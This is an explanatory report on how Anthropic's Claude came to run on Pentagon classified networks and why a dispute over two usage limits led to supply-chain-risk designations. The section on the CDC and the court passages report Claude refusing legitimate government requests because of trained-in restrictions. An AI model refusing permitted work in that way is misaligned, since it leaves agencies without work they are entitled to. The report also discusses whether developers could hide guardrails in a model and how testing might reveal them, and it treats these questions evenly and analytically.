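# Anthropic's absence from the Pentagon's May 2026 classified AI agreements

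## How Claude came to be used on classified military networks

On 1 May 2026 the US Department of Defense announced agreements with seven technology companies to run their AI on its classified networks, and it added an eighth within hours. Anthropic, whose AI model Claude was already running on those networks, was not among them.

The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's contract terms barred using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In early 2026 the Pentagon insisted on terms allowing any lawful use of Claude. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon formally declared the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results. Much of the argument in both cases concerns facts from before the dispute, especially how much control Anthropic kept over Claude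 once it was on military systems.

### Classified networks and Impact Levels

A classified network carries information that the government has marked as secret or higher because its release could damage national security. The Pentagon keeps these networks separate from the public internet, and only people with a security clearance may use them. Ordinary customers of an AI company send their questions over the internet to the company's servers, but users on a closed network can't do this. A copy of the model has to run on servers inside the network, and the questions and answers stay there too.

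The Pentagon grades cloud computing services by "Impact Level", a number that rises with the sensitivity of the data a service may hold. Levels 4 and 5 cover sensitive but unclassified data. Level 6 covers secret data, and Level 7 is a semi-official label for the most highly classified data. The May 2026 agreements concern Levels 6 and 7.

### From Palantir's software to a direct contract

Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Judge Rita Lin, who decided the lawsuit in San Francisco, treats this as undisputed in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The appeals judges in Washington give the same year in an order excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), and add that the Pentagon used Claude "in connection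 with various military operations".

Claude reached classified military networks through contractors. In November 2024 Anthropic announced a partnership with Palantir, a data-analysis company with a large military business, and Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing arm. Anthropic supplied Claude, which officials used on its partners' platforms. In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened the San Francisco case, Anthropic says this allowed Claude to process complex data quickly, spot trends, review documents and help officials make urgent decisions. Much of the Pentagon's use of Claude was through Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines military data so that staff can analyse it and identify possible targets.

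From March 2025 the Pentagon had Claude Gov, a version made for national security customers, again through the partners' platforms. The public learned of it three months later. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases AI models exclusive to US national security customers* (2025), published on 5 June, reported that national security agencies had already deployed the models and that only people working in classified environments could use them. Claude Gov differs from ordinary Claude mainly in what it will agree to do. Commercial Claude may refuse to work with classified papers, since a member of the public who holds one probably should not, but intelligence analysts handle such papers all day. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* advertised models that "refuse less when engaging with classified information" and better understand intelligence and defence documents.

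The government also had to approve the company and its product, which it did separately. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, the Pentagon body that vets contractors, examined Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance, which allows a company to support classified projects. In June 2025 the Pentagon and the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, authorised Claude for work at Impact Levels 4 and 5, the highest levels for unclassified data. This authorisation did not by itself give Claude access to classified networks, but Claude was already on them inside Palantir's systems.

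Anthropic reached its first direct agreement with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office in July 2025. The agreement was to run for two years and was worth up to $200 million. Anthropic described it as a prototype "other transaction agreement", a contract that lets the Pentagon pay for experimental work outside its ordinary purchasing rules. The company would identify where AI could help most, build working prototypes trained further on Pentagon data, and advise on how adversaries might use AI against the United States. Google, OpenAI and xAI got similar agreements with the same ceiling. Anthropic's complaint cites press reports from February 2026 that Claude was the Pentagon's most widely used frontier model, meaning one of the most capable then available, and the only one on its classified systems.

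A month after the July agreement, Anthropic and the General Services Administration announced an agreement to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of the federal government.

### Three kinds of restriction

A developer can restrict a model while training it, while people are using it, and in the contract. Commercial Claude has all three kinds of restriction, and Claude Gov has a looser version of each.

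A language model learns from enormous amounts of text, and its developer then trains it further to help with some requests and decline others. For example, according to the D.C. Circuit's ruling in the Washington lawsuit, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Anthropic has disabled Claude's ability to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. It also trains Claude to follow a "constitution", a written set of principles that includes balancing helpfulness against harm and respecting privacy and political freedom. The effects of training remain in every copy of a model, including one on a closed network. Claude Gov has been through such training too, but Anthropic says it is less likely to refuse requests about classified documents, military operations or threat analysis.

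While the commercial product is in use, separate safeguards detect activity that Anthropic considers harmful and can sometimes interrupt it. Claude Gov has only a limited safeguard, which assigns and records a risk score for each prompt (a user's request to the model). The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic cannot see these scores and that the safeguard cannot intervene or affect the model's behaviour.

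Anthropic's usage policy is a set of contract terms on what customers may do with Claude. The companies whose platforms carried Claude agreed to a special version for military work. Nothing in the software enforces these terms. If a Pentagon office broke them, the breach would not stop Claude from working, and Anthropic would have no direct way of finding out. If Anthropic did learn of the breach, it would have the ordinary remedies for breach of contract.

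Anthropic's role ends when it hands the model to the Pentagon or to a contractor. A deployed model does not learn or drift, and Anthropic cannot open it, alter it, shut it down or read what users type. The company cannot send out a small update, as a maker of ordinary software would, so it has to train a whole new model to replace the old one. Each new model must pass tests run by the Pentagon and the cloud providers before anyone may use it in operations. The testers give the model prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its behaviour with known baselines and with human answers, while Anthropic only responds to feedback. Most of this account comes from Anthropic's own witnesses, who have an interest in the matter, but Lin said the evidence that the company cannot reach a deployed model was unrebutted. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the Washington case, concludes that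 the company can influence the military's models "only prior to operational deployment".

That qualification leaves room for the Pentagon's concern. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, reports that the government feared undisclosed guardrails inside Anthropic's products. A company with no access to a model after delivery may still have trained guardrails into it beforehand, and users might discover them only when the model declined a task. The D.C. Circuit judges gave this weight, writing that Anthropic admits to encoding restrictions into Claude and that "on more than one occasion" these had stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin looked instead at the tests and observed that the Pentagon's own record gave no reason why they would fail to reveal a hidden bias. The two courts were mostly looking at different stages of the model's development and use, and the facts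 each relied on are compatible.

### The refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention

The government's lawyers in San Francisco repeatedly raised a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency.

The CDC's problem came from the model it was using, the general commercial version, which had the restrictions Anthropic builds in for the public. The agency had no version adapted to its work. The usage policy could not have caused the problem directly, because contract terms do not control the model's responses. Once Anthropic learned of the problem, it worked with the government and outside partners to make the model usable for the agency. In an email in the Pentagon's file, the company described the matter as "now almost resolved". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of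 California found no sign that the CDC thought the restrictions malicious or careless, or that it was unhappy with the fix.

The incident is fair evidence for part of the Pentagon's case. Restrictions built into a model can interfere with a government body's legitimate work, and a commander in the middle of an operation could not wait for the supplier to fix the problem. The incident is weak evidence about Claude Gov, which Anthropic made so that national security users would meet fewer such refusals. It is even weaker evidence of sabotage, because users could see the refusals and Anthropic helped to remove them.

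### What the military terms allowed, and the two limits

Anthropic's policy for ordinary customers bars them from exploiting cyber vulnerabilities, designing weapons, or watching people without their consent. A military would have little use for Claude under those terms. By January 2026, the policy for Pentagon work was much looser and permitted offensive cyber operations (attacks on an adversary's computer systems), analysis of foreign intelligence, and some intelligence collection. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that the military was also using Claude for operational planning, modelling and simulation.

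The military policy kept two prohibitions throughout, which the San Francisco court's record describes as bans on "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". Other documents word the bans slightly differently, and some of the differences matter. In its complaint, Anthropic refers to lethal autonomous warfare "without human oversight", which makes clear that the company did not object to every weapon with some autonomy. The D.C. Circuit's summary of the dispute refers to "domestic surveillance" without the word "mass", which would be a much broader ban than the one Anthropic says it wanted.

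Amodei gave the fullest definitions in a statement published on 26 February 2026, late in the dispute. He defined fully autonomous weapons as those that choose and attack targets with no human involved at any point. He accepted partly autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine, and acknowledged that fully autonomous ones might one day prove critical to national defence. He objected that current AI is too unreliable for them and that the proper guardrails do not yet exist. Because this limit depends on the state of the technology, better models could in principle remove the reason for it.

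The limit on surveillance has a different basis. Amodei supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence, but he ruled out mass domestic surveillance, while conceding that some of it may be legal. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but a capable model could automatically combine them into a picture of any person's life, and do so for a whole population. In Amodei's view, the law permits this only because it has not caught up with AI. More accurate models would not resolve his objection, because they would make such surveillance more effective. This limit also goes further than a promise to obey the law, since it denies the Pentagon uses that the law may well allow.

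Both limits were in force while the Pentagon brought Claude into its operations and its vetting agency cleared the company. According to Anthropic, the Pentagon "did not object" to them when it began using Claude Gov. This is Anthropic's own account, and not objecting is weaker evidence of acceptance than signing would be, especially since it was the contractors who had agreed to the policy. Still, neither court found any sign of trouble in those years. Lin noted that the Pentagon had identified no supply-chain risk from Anthropic before 2 March 2026. The majority in Washington, quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), wrote that through 2024 and 2025 the department took no adverse action against the company and sought to expand the relationship. The planned expansion included GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform for commercial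 AI models. When the two sides began discussing adding Claude to it in the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to give up its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses".

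## The contract talks that failed, December 2025 to February 2026

Anthropic and the Pentagon negotiated for about five months without agreeing on a contract. Anthropic says the talks about GenAI.mil, which handles unclassified work, began in September 2025. It told the court in Washington that the Pentagon had never before insisted on "all lawful uses". Contractors and subcontractors would also have been allowed all lawful uses. Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions in its usage policy but kept the two limits.

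Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering and a former Uber executive, negotiated for the Pentagon. He and Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract language from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026, and the emails became public at the end of June through the San Francisco case. Michael may have had a personal interest in the outcome, because his financial disclosures listed stock in xAI, an Anthropic competitor, according to The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026). That is a reason to read his account with care, but by January his demand was department policy for every AI supplier.

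### The missile question

*Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Amodei's answer to a hypothetical question outraged Michael in early December. Michael had asked him about an attack in which hypersonic missiles were flying towards the United States and Claude could help to stop them.

*Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War*, by the military blogger CDR Salamander (2026), transcribes a podcast interview in which Michael gave a longer version. Michael said that when he took over the department's AI work, he found 25 pages of restrictions in Anthropic's contract, including bans on battlefield management and missile defence. He called in the company's representatives and asked them about hypothetical cases. In the first, a swarm of drones attacks a base where a thousand soldiers are asleep, and AI separates the decoys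 from the real drones and aims a laser. He said they thought they could work on that. In the second, a Chinese hypersonic missile is on its way and there are two minutes to shoot it down from space. Michael said they answered "call me", and that 20 people were in the room listening.

Anthropic denies this, and told Albergotti that its drafts had allowed missile defence. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026) described the two accounts as "starkly different". Michael gave a plainer account in his written declaration to the San Francisco court than on the podcast. He placed the exchange at a meeting on 4 December, where he alleged that Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits.

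Both sides could be partly right. Anthropic's drafts may have allowed missile defence, and one of its executives, pressed on a hard case, may still have offered to resolve it by telephone. That would be a poor answer for a commander with two minutes to act, but it is weak evidence for Michael's later claim that Anthropic wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Judge Lin found that this claim rested on Anthropic's offer to make exceptions to its own policy, and that nothing in the record showed the company seeking any control beyond that policy. Missile defence is also an odd example, because shooting down a missile need not kill anyone, so a ban on lethal autonomous warfare may not have covered it.

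### The January memorandum and the emails

*Read the Emails Revealing How Anthropic’s Pentagon Relationship Fell Apart* (Ramkumar, Somerville and Esteban, 2026) reports that the talks then stalled for several weeks, partly because Amodei was ill in December. During that time, Hegseth made the Pentagon's demand a general rule. In a memorandum on AI strategy of 9 January 2026, he ordered that "any DoW contract through which AI services are procured" must include the "any lawful use" term. The heading above the order included the phrase "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". In a speech at SpaceX that month, reported by the Daily Herald, he said he wanted military AI "without ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications". He also announced that xAI's model, Grok, would join GenAI.mil. OpenAI said in early February that it would join too.

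The memorandum left Michael much less room to bargain. Until then, he could have treated Anthropic's limits as a problem with one contract. Afterward, an exception for Anthropic would have gone against a written order from the secretary, and other suppliers could have asked for the same exception.

Michael wrote to Amodei on 14 January, "hoping that we are closer to engaging with your revised POV". Amodei replied the next day, explaining his proposed guardrails in detail. He said that they came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that the company was not "second-guessing" the department's operational expertise. But he kept both limits. Michael replied that this was "just not workable" and offered "one more chance to align on core principles" before the two sides parted. *Read the Tense Emails Between the Pentagon (Former Uber Exec) and Anthropic* (Dellinger,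 2026) reproduces the correspondence.

Amodei had tried to distinguish defensive weapons from offensive ones. Michael rejected this, writing that "there is no distinction in our world". He had a point, because the same drone can guard a convoy or attack one. With an exemption for defensive systems, military lawyers would have had to argue over which weapons qualified.

Amodei objected to "all lawful uses" mainly because US law allows some domestic surveillance, so a promise to obey the law would not rule it out. He also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the person using it intended. Michael asked Anthropic to trust the department and its "principle of all lawful use cases".

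Meanwhile the argument had become public. Amodei published a long essay in January that called for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies, and he discussed the subject with the New York Times on 12 February. Newspapers reported on the talks, citing unnamed sources. Amodei and Michael both complained in their emails about the "noise", and Amodei objected to remarks by senior administration officials. On 15 February he wrote to Michael that "some of our intent may have gotten lost" in the exchange of legal language, according to Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026).

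The private correspondence stayed polite. Amodei offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one. Still, the two sides did not agree on a draft. On 26 February, the day before the Pentagon's deadline, Amodei told Michael that the Pentagon's latest wording seemed to "completely remove our redlines".

### The question about an overseas operation

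During these talks, a remark by an Anthropic executive added to the Pentagon's distrust. Michael later complained, in his memorandum justifying the designations, that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of their technology "during a time of active military operations". The San Francisco court calls this the "Operation Incident" and does not name the operation. Press reports identified it as the January 2026 raid in Venezuela in which US forces captured President Nicolás Maduro.

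Michael said in a declaration of 17 March that an executive, whom he didn't name, had made the remark to a company that supplies the Pentagon with operational software, and had questioned whether the use of Claude was proper. Anthropic says it had no objection. The government does not dispute that Amodei told the Pentagon this before the designations, and he wrote publicly that Anthropic had "never raised objections to particular military operations". The Pentagon's file does not show what the executive asked. As Lin pointed out, the question could have been whether Claude was able to do the task, or whether the task was moral or legal.

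Even by Michael's account, Anthropic's limits did not hinder the military in this case. He wrote that the existing contract "clearly permitted" the use, and he identified nothing Anthropic did to stop it. Amodei told the Pentagon during the talks that he knew of no operation that the restrictions had obstructed.

The Pentagon worried that a supplier who had asked questions after one raid might refuse to support another. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports Michael's account of when defence leaders realised how indispensable Anthropic had become and saw the risk of losing access. The worry was reasonable, because the department had only one frontier model on its classified systems. But the natural remedy was to find more suppliers, which Michael says he was already trying to do. The Pentagon would have needed them just as much if Anthropic had given up both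 limits.

### The ultimatum of 24 February

Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, met Hegseth in Washington on Tuesday 24 February. Heck later described the meeting to the court, and the government has not disputed her account. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", said he would love to work with the company and called its concerns "understandable". But he said the department had many other suppliers, who had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over it. He did not say that Claude was unsafe or that anyone had compromised it. WRTV's *Hegseth reportedly gives Anthropic deadline to allow unrestricted AI military use* cites a person familiar with the meeting, who called it cordial and said Amodei did not move on either limit.

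Hegseth ended by giving Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". That was three days, though Michael remembered it as "a week". If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would immediately designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the department, anyone affiliated with the department, or any other federal agency. Alternatively, the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president make companies put national defence orders first. In that case the government would declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the two limits.

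Amodei called the threats "inherently contradictory", since one implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the other that Claude was essential to it. Those two views are compatible, because a department can depend heavily on a product and distrust the company that makes it, and the dependence makes the distrust more serious. But if the Pentagon really feared that Anthropic might tamper with its models, it would make little sense to force the company to go on supplying them. The two threats fit together better as ways of putting pressure on Anthropic, because each would hurt a company that wanted to keep both its limits and its customers.

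### Amodei's refusal

Amodei answered publicly on 26 February, in the statement that also defined the two limits. He wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree to the request. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that it could choose contractors closer to its own vision. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the department to make autonomous weapons more reliable, but the department had not accepted. If the department dropped Claude, he said, Anthropic would help it switch providers without disrupting operations, and would keep its models available for as long as necessary on the terms Anthropic had proposed.

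That same day the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. If so, the two sides were fighting over whether the contract should prohibit things that neither wanted done. But Amodei, unlike Parnell, believed that some mass surveillance was legal, so a promise to obey the law meant less to Anthropic than it did to the Pentagon.

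Fortune (2026) reported that Michael called Amodei a liar with a "God complex" on the eve of the deadline, after Anthropic turned down what the Pentagon described as its best and final offer.

Press accounts suggest that in the last hours the two sides made some progress on the wording but could not agree on surveillance. On Friday afternoon Anthropic learned that the Pentagon still wanted to use Claude to analyse bulk data about Americans, such as their search histories, movements and card payments, and the company would not agree. At 3:47 p.m., before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation a little over an hour later. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), published that day, Anthropic complained that neither the Pentagon nor the White House had told it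 directly where the negotiations stood.

Michael later gave a different account of how the talks ended. In the podcast interview, he said that Anthropic had pulled out on the Thursday and had compared Trump, Elon Musk and Sam Altman to dictators. In his statement that day, Amodei did not mention any of the three and wrote that his "strong preference" was to continue serving the department.

### What the law allows on autonomous weapons

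No federal law bans weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. The main rules are in Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". The weapon must go through realistic testing, and its use must comply with the law of war, which forbids attacks aimed at civilians.

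Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before the military fields them. As under secretary for research and engineering, Michael is one of the officials who must approve development. Some weapons are exempt, including supervised systems that hit objects such as incoming missiles to defend bases and ships against sudden or overwhelming attacks. Michael's drone swarm is close to this exempt category, which may be why Anthropic's representatives found it the easier case.

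The directive does not require a person to approve each attack. "Appropriate" judgement might mean that a commander decides where, when and against what kind of target to release a weapon, then leaves the rest to the machine. The Pentagon is right that it already has rules for such weapons, but those rules govern how the weapons are built and used and do not amount to Anthropic's ban.

Suppose the Pentagon wanted armed drones to patrol enemy territory, with Claude examining the camera images, deciding which vehicles were military and ordering the drones to destroy them without a human confirming the targets. The Pentagon could lawfully use this system if it passed its tests and reviews and the commander had good grounds to expect it to tell military vehicles from civilian ones. Anthropic's limit would forbid this use, but would still allow Claude to pick out the same vehicles for an officer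 who then decided whether to attack.

A directive is also easier to change than a statute, because the secretary can rewrite it without asking Congress. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in an urgent military need. A ban in a contract would remain until both parties agreed to change it, which is why Anthropic would value one and why the Pentagon did not want one.

### The gaps in surveillance law

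Surveillance of Americans is subject to stricter rules than autonomous weapons are, but those rules leave a large gap for data that the government buys. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches, and in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a person's phone-location history from a mobile phone company. *Carpenter* was about records that the government compels a company to hand over, but data brokers collect similar records from phone apps and advertisers and sell them to anyone willing to pay.

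The Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the Pentagon, told a senator in 2021 that it buys phone-location data and does not think the Carpenter ruling requires it to get a warrant. The Pentagon's rules for intelligence work treat information the public can buy as "publicly available". Staff must have an authorised purpose for collecting it, but they don't need a judge's permission.

For example, a Pentagon counterintelligence office might buy a year of location and browsing records for the residents of an American city. It could ask Claude to match the records to names, work out each person's habits and contacts, and list everyone whose movements suggested contact with foreign officials. Courts have not settled whether combining data in this way would require a warrant, and no clear rule forbids it, but Anthropic's limit would prohibit it. An analyst could still use Claude to study one suspected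 spy, because Amodei supports lawful counterintelligence.

These laws date from a time when reading such records took a great deal of work. An agency could buy data on a million people but lacked the analysts to study them all, which gave most people some practical privacy. A model that can read everything removes that protection without any change in the law. In the Washington case, the civil liberties groups ACLU and CDT asked to file a brief on the importance of Anthropic's advocacy for guardrails (*Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union*, 2026).

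Anthropic's limit on "mass" surveillance is also unclear. It clearly covers monitoring a whole city and not a single suspect, but the word "mass" does not settle whether an analyst could check 300 people who attended the same conference, or 5,000 employees of a defence contractor. The Pentagon could fairly object that it might learn what the rule meant only in a dispute with its supplier.

### The case against limits set by a supplier

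The *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* from the US District Court for the Northern District of California fairly summarizes the disagreement in its opening. Anthropic says Claude is not ready for the two uses, and the Pentagon says that it, not a private company, must decide what its AI tools can safely do.

The Pentagon argues that voters who dislike how the military uses AI can replace the president, who commands the armed forces, and the Congress that writes the laws and funds the weapons, but can't vote out Anthropic's directors. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said in April that "military authority and operational control" belong to the commander-in-chief and the department, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. In its view, a supplier should not be able to block a use of AI that Congress has left legal,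 and someone who thinks surveillance law is out of date can ask Congress to change it.

Michael compared Claude to an aircraft. Boeing and Lockheed do not tell the Pentagon where it may fly the planes it buys. But aircraft makers do set limits on speed, weight and altitude, and Anthropic's argument about unreliable weapons is similar, which weakens his comparison. However, an air force can decide to exceed a maker's limits in an emergency and accept the risk, while Anthropic wanted a binding promise. Aircraft manuals also contain nothing like the surveillance limit, which is a judgement about how a government should treat its citizens.

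The Pentagon also has a good practical reason to want the same terms from every supplier, even if Anthropic's limits are wise and it was acting in good faith. CDR Salamander recalls planning operations in Afghanistan, where each country that sent troops attached its own conditions. A district might have 2,500 allied soldiers, of whom only 100 could go on combat missions. Even mild conditions would be a burden if several AI companies each added their own. An officer might have to check which model could do a task before starting it, and software that combined several models would have to follow all their rules at once.

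Hegseth's word "veto" combines two claims. The first, that Anthropic could stop an operation while it was happening, has little support, since the company had no access to a deployed model. But the two limits would have been a veto in another sense, because the Pentagon would have given up two kinds of use in advance, and a department that keeps its contracts would obey the terms whether or not Anthropic could enforce them. The Pentagon's objection to that was fair, but it applies to any contract in which a seller restricts what the buyer may do.

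### The case for Anthropic's limits

On weapons, Anthropic argues that a company should not supply a product for a use in which it expects the product to fail. Models like Claude sometimes produce false information or get a situation wrong, and these errors are more dangerous when the models act without supervision. A mistake in choosing a target may kill civilians or American troops. Anthropic told the San Francisco court that it had never tested Claude for either of the forbidden uses. Hegseth did not argue at the February meeting that Claude was ready to control weapons.

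This makes a strong case for a warning, but a weaker one for a ban. The Pentagon tests its weapons and could reject Claude if it performed badly. It also knows more than Anthropic about combat, including how often human soldiers make mistakes, which is the standard a machine would have to meet. Anthropic would reply that it knows more about the model. Tests can cover only some of the situations a weapon might face, and the people who trained the model can better guess how it will behave in the rest. Neither side had all the knowledge it needed, so Amodei's offer of joint research was sensible. With evidence from that research, they could have agreed on a standard for lifting the limit. This would have answered part of the Pentagon's objection, because the limit would then have depended on test results rather than on Anthropic's opinion.

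Anthropic was asking to withhold its help from surveillance that might be legal, because it thought the law inadequate. Private companies are normally free to do this, just as a printer can refuse a lawful job. Anthropic has said throughout that the Pentagon is free to choose a different supplier.

In February 2026 no other supplier was ready to take over. Anthropic's refusal therefore had more effect than an ordinary company's would have, and for a time its terms would have determined what the military could do with the best AI available to it. The democratic argument gets most of its force from this influence, but Anthropic would lose it once other companies' models were running on the same networks. Until then, the Pentagon could have accepted Amodei's offer to let it keep using Claude within the two limits, as it had for more than a year, while it brought in suppliers who accepted the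 Pentagon's terms.

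## The supply-chain-risk designations and the ban on contractors

Between 27 February and 6 March 2026, the government took five measures against Anthropic. They bound different people and had different legal backing, though news reports often described them as a single ban.

| Measure | Who was bound | What they had to stop | Starting when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's post, 27 February | All federal agencies | All use of Anthropic's technology | At once, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and similar users |
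| Hegseth's post, 27 February | Every company doing business with the military | All commercial activity with Anthropic, military or not | At once |
| Section 3252 designation, 3 March | The Pentagon and its contractors | Buying from Anthropic for national security systems | At once; Anthropic received notice on 4 March |
| Section 4713 designation, 3 March | The Pentagon and its contractors | Using Anthropic's products on Pentagon contracts | At once; Anthropic received notice on 4 March |
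| Removal order, 6 March | Pentagon offices, and contractors on Pentagon work | Keeping or using any Anthropic product | Within 180 days, by 2 September |

### The two posts of 27 February

In a Truth Social post, Trump told every agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology". He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during the phase-out. He cited no statute, and his order covered agencies with no national security role.

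Agencies began complying within hours. The record before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California shows that the General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, its AI service for other agencies, and that the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude. State Department staff were told "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". In the following days, the Treasury stopped using Claude and the National Nuclear Security Administration sent Anthropic stop-work orders. Some steps were provisional. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, suspended access only until it had further guidance.

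The agencies were acting on Trump's post itself. A 2018 law lets the government formally exclude a supplier from every agency, through a process that starts with a recommendation from an interagency council. The law firm Wiley Rein noted in Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* that the government had issued no exclusion order under that law and no government-wide instructions for carrying out the post.

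In a post on X, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal". He directed his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk and said that Anthropic would keep serving the military for up to six months. He also announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic", effective immediately.

Taken literally, this ban applied far beyond the Pentagon. It would have barred even a caterer with a contract at an army base from paying for a Claude subscription. Google and Amazon Web Services, which both sell to the Pentagon, would have had to choose between Anthropic and the military. Anthropic disclosed in the Washington case that each owns at least 10% of its stock.

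The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to impose this ban, and argued that the court should therefore assume he had not meant it. But a cautious contractor still had reason to obey. Hegseth had called the decision "final" and never withdrew it, and the lawyers would not agree to a court order blocking it. The Pentagon also has wide freedom in choosing its contractors, so it could have punished a company that ignored the ban by quietly giving the next contract to someone else.

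A week later, Michael described a much narrower restriction. Semafor quotes him saying on a podcast that he did not want Lockheed Martin to use Anthropic's model to design weapons for him, but that if Boeing wanted to use it to build commercial jets, "have at it".

### The two laws on supply-chain risk

The formal designations rest on two statutes that Congress wrote to guard against sabotage. Congress passed what is now section 3252 in 2010 because it feared that a global computer industry had left military networks open to attack. It passed section 4713 in 2018, when it was worried about the Russian software maker Kaspersky and the Chinese equipment makers Huawei and ZTE. Anthropic says it is the first American company to receive such a designation. As far as Anthropic knows, the government had never before used section 4713 against anyone, and had used the wider 2018 law only once, against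 a Swiss company with Russian backing.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | The defence secretary and the secretaries of the army, navy and air force | The head of any executive agency |
| What it covers | National security systems, such as those for intelligence, military command and weapons | Information technology and telecommunications generally, including cloud services |
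| Who might pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Required findings | The action is necessary to protect national security, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same, with a statement of which purchases are affected |
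| Advice needed first | Consultation with procurement or other relevant officials | A joint recommendation from the agency's chief acquisition and chief information officers |
| Notice to the supplier | None required in advance | Notice, normally with the reasons, and 30 days to respond |
| Urgent cases | No separate procedure | The agency may act first, then must give notice and consider the reply as soon as practicable |
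| Court | None named; Anthropic sued in a federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |

Neither law requires proof that a supplier has done anything wrong. Both concern the risk that someone "may" do so, which helps the Pentagon because it can act to prevent sabotage without waiting for it to happen.

The word "adversary" makes section 3252 the harder law to use against an American company, particularly one with a Top Secret facility clearance. In its 2012 instructions for applying an earlier version of the law, the Pentagon described the danger as coming from "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". "Other hostile elements" might include an American company, but the Pentagon would have to show why Anthropic was hostile in that sense.

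In section 4713, "any person" plainly includes Anthropic, so the dispute is over which acts the section covers. Anthropic reads "otherwise manipulate" in light of the preceding references to sabotage and malice, and concludes that Congress meant covert, hostile acts. On a broader reading, a developer manipulates a product if it trains the product to refuse things the customer wants it to do. That reading would help the Pentagon's case, but it would also cover much ordinary product design, because every developer decides what its model will refuse to do.

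The U.S. Code's *Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk* (section 3252) also shows that Congress recently made the law easier to use. Until December 2024 the secretary needed a joint recommendation from two senior officials, based on a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence and security. Congress then reduced that requirement to consultation, but the Pentagon's own regulations still called for a recommendation based on an assessment by the intelligence under secretary. In Anthropic's case Michael wrote the assessment. He said that reorganisations in 2025 had given his office responsibility for supply-chain assessments of AI, but this meant that the official negotiating with Anthropic also assessed the risk it posed.

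### How the Pentagon made the designations

Hegseth ordered the designation on Friday, 27 February. Michael's memorandum is dated Monday, 2 March. On Tuesday, 3 March, the Pentagon's acquisition chief and its chief information officer recommended the designation, and Hegseth signed it. The only earlier document offered in support was a contractor's background report on Anthropic from 26 February, two days after Hegseth first threatened the designation. The district court found no evidence in that report of the risks the Pentagon later described.

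Before the formal process began, Hegseth told the public that his decision was final. Anthropic argues that this reversed the order Congress set, since officials are supposed to advise the secretary before he decides. The government replied that an official may favour a result before the process begins. That is fair in general, but Hegseth had already announced a final decision, and the process took two working days.

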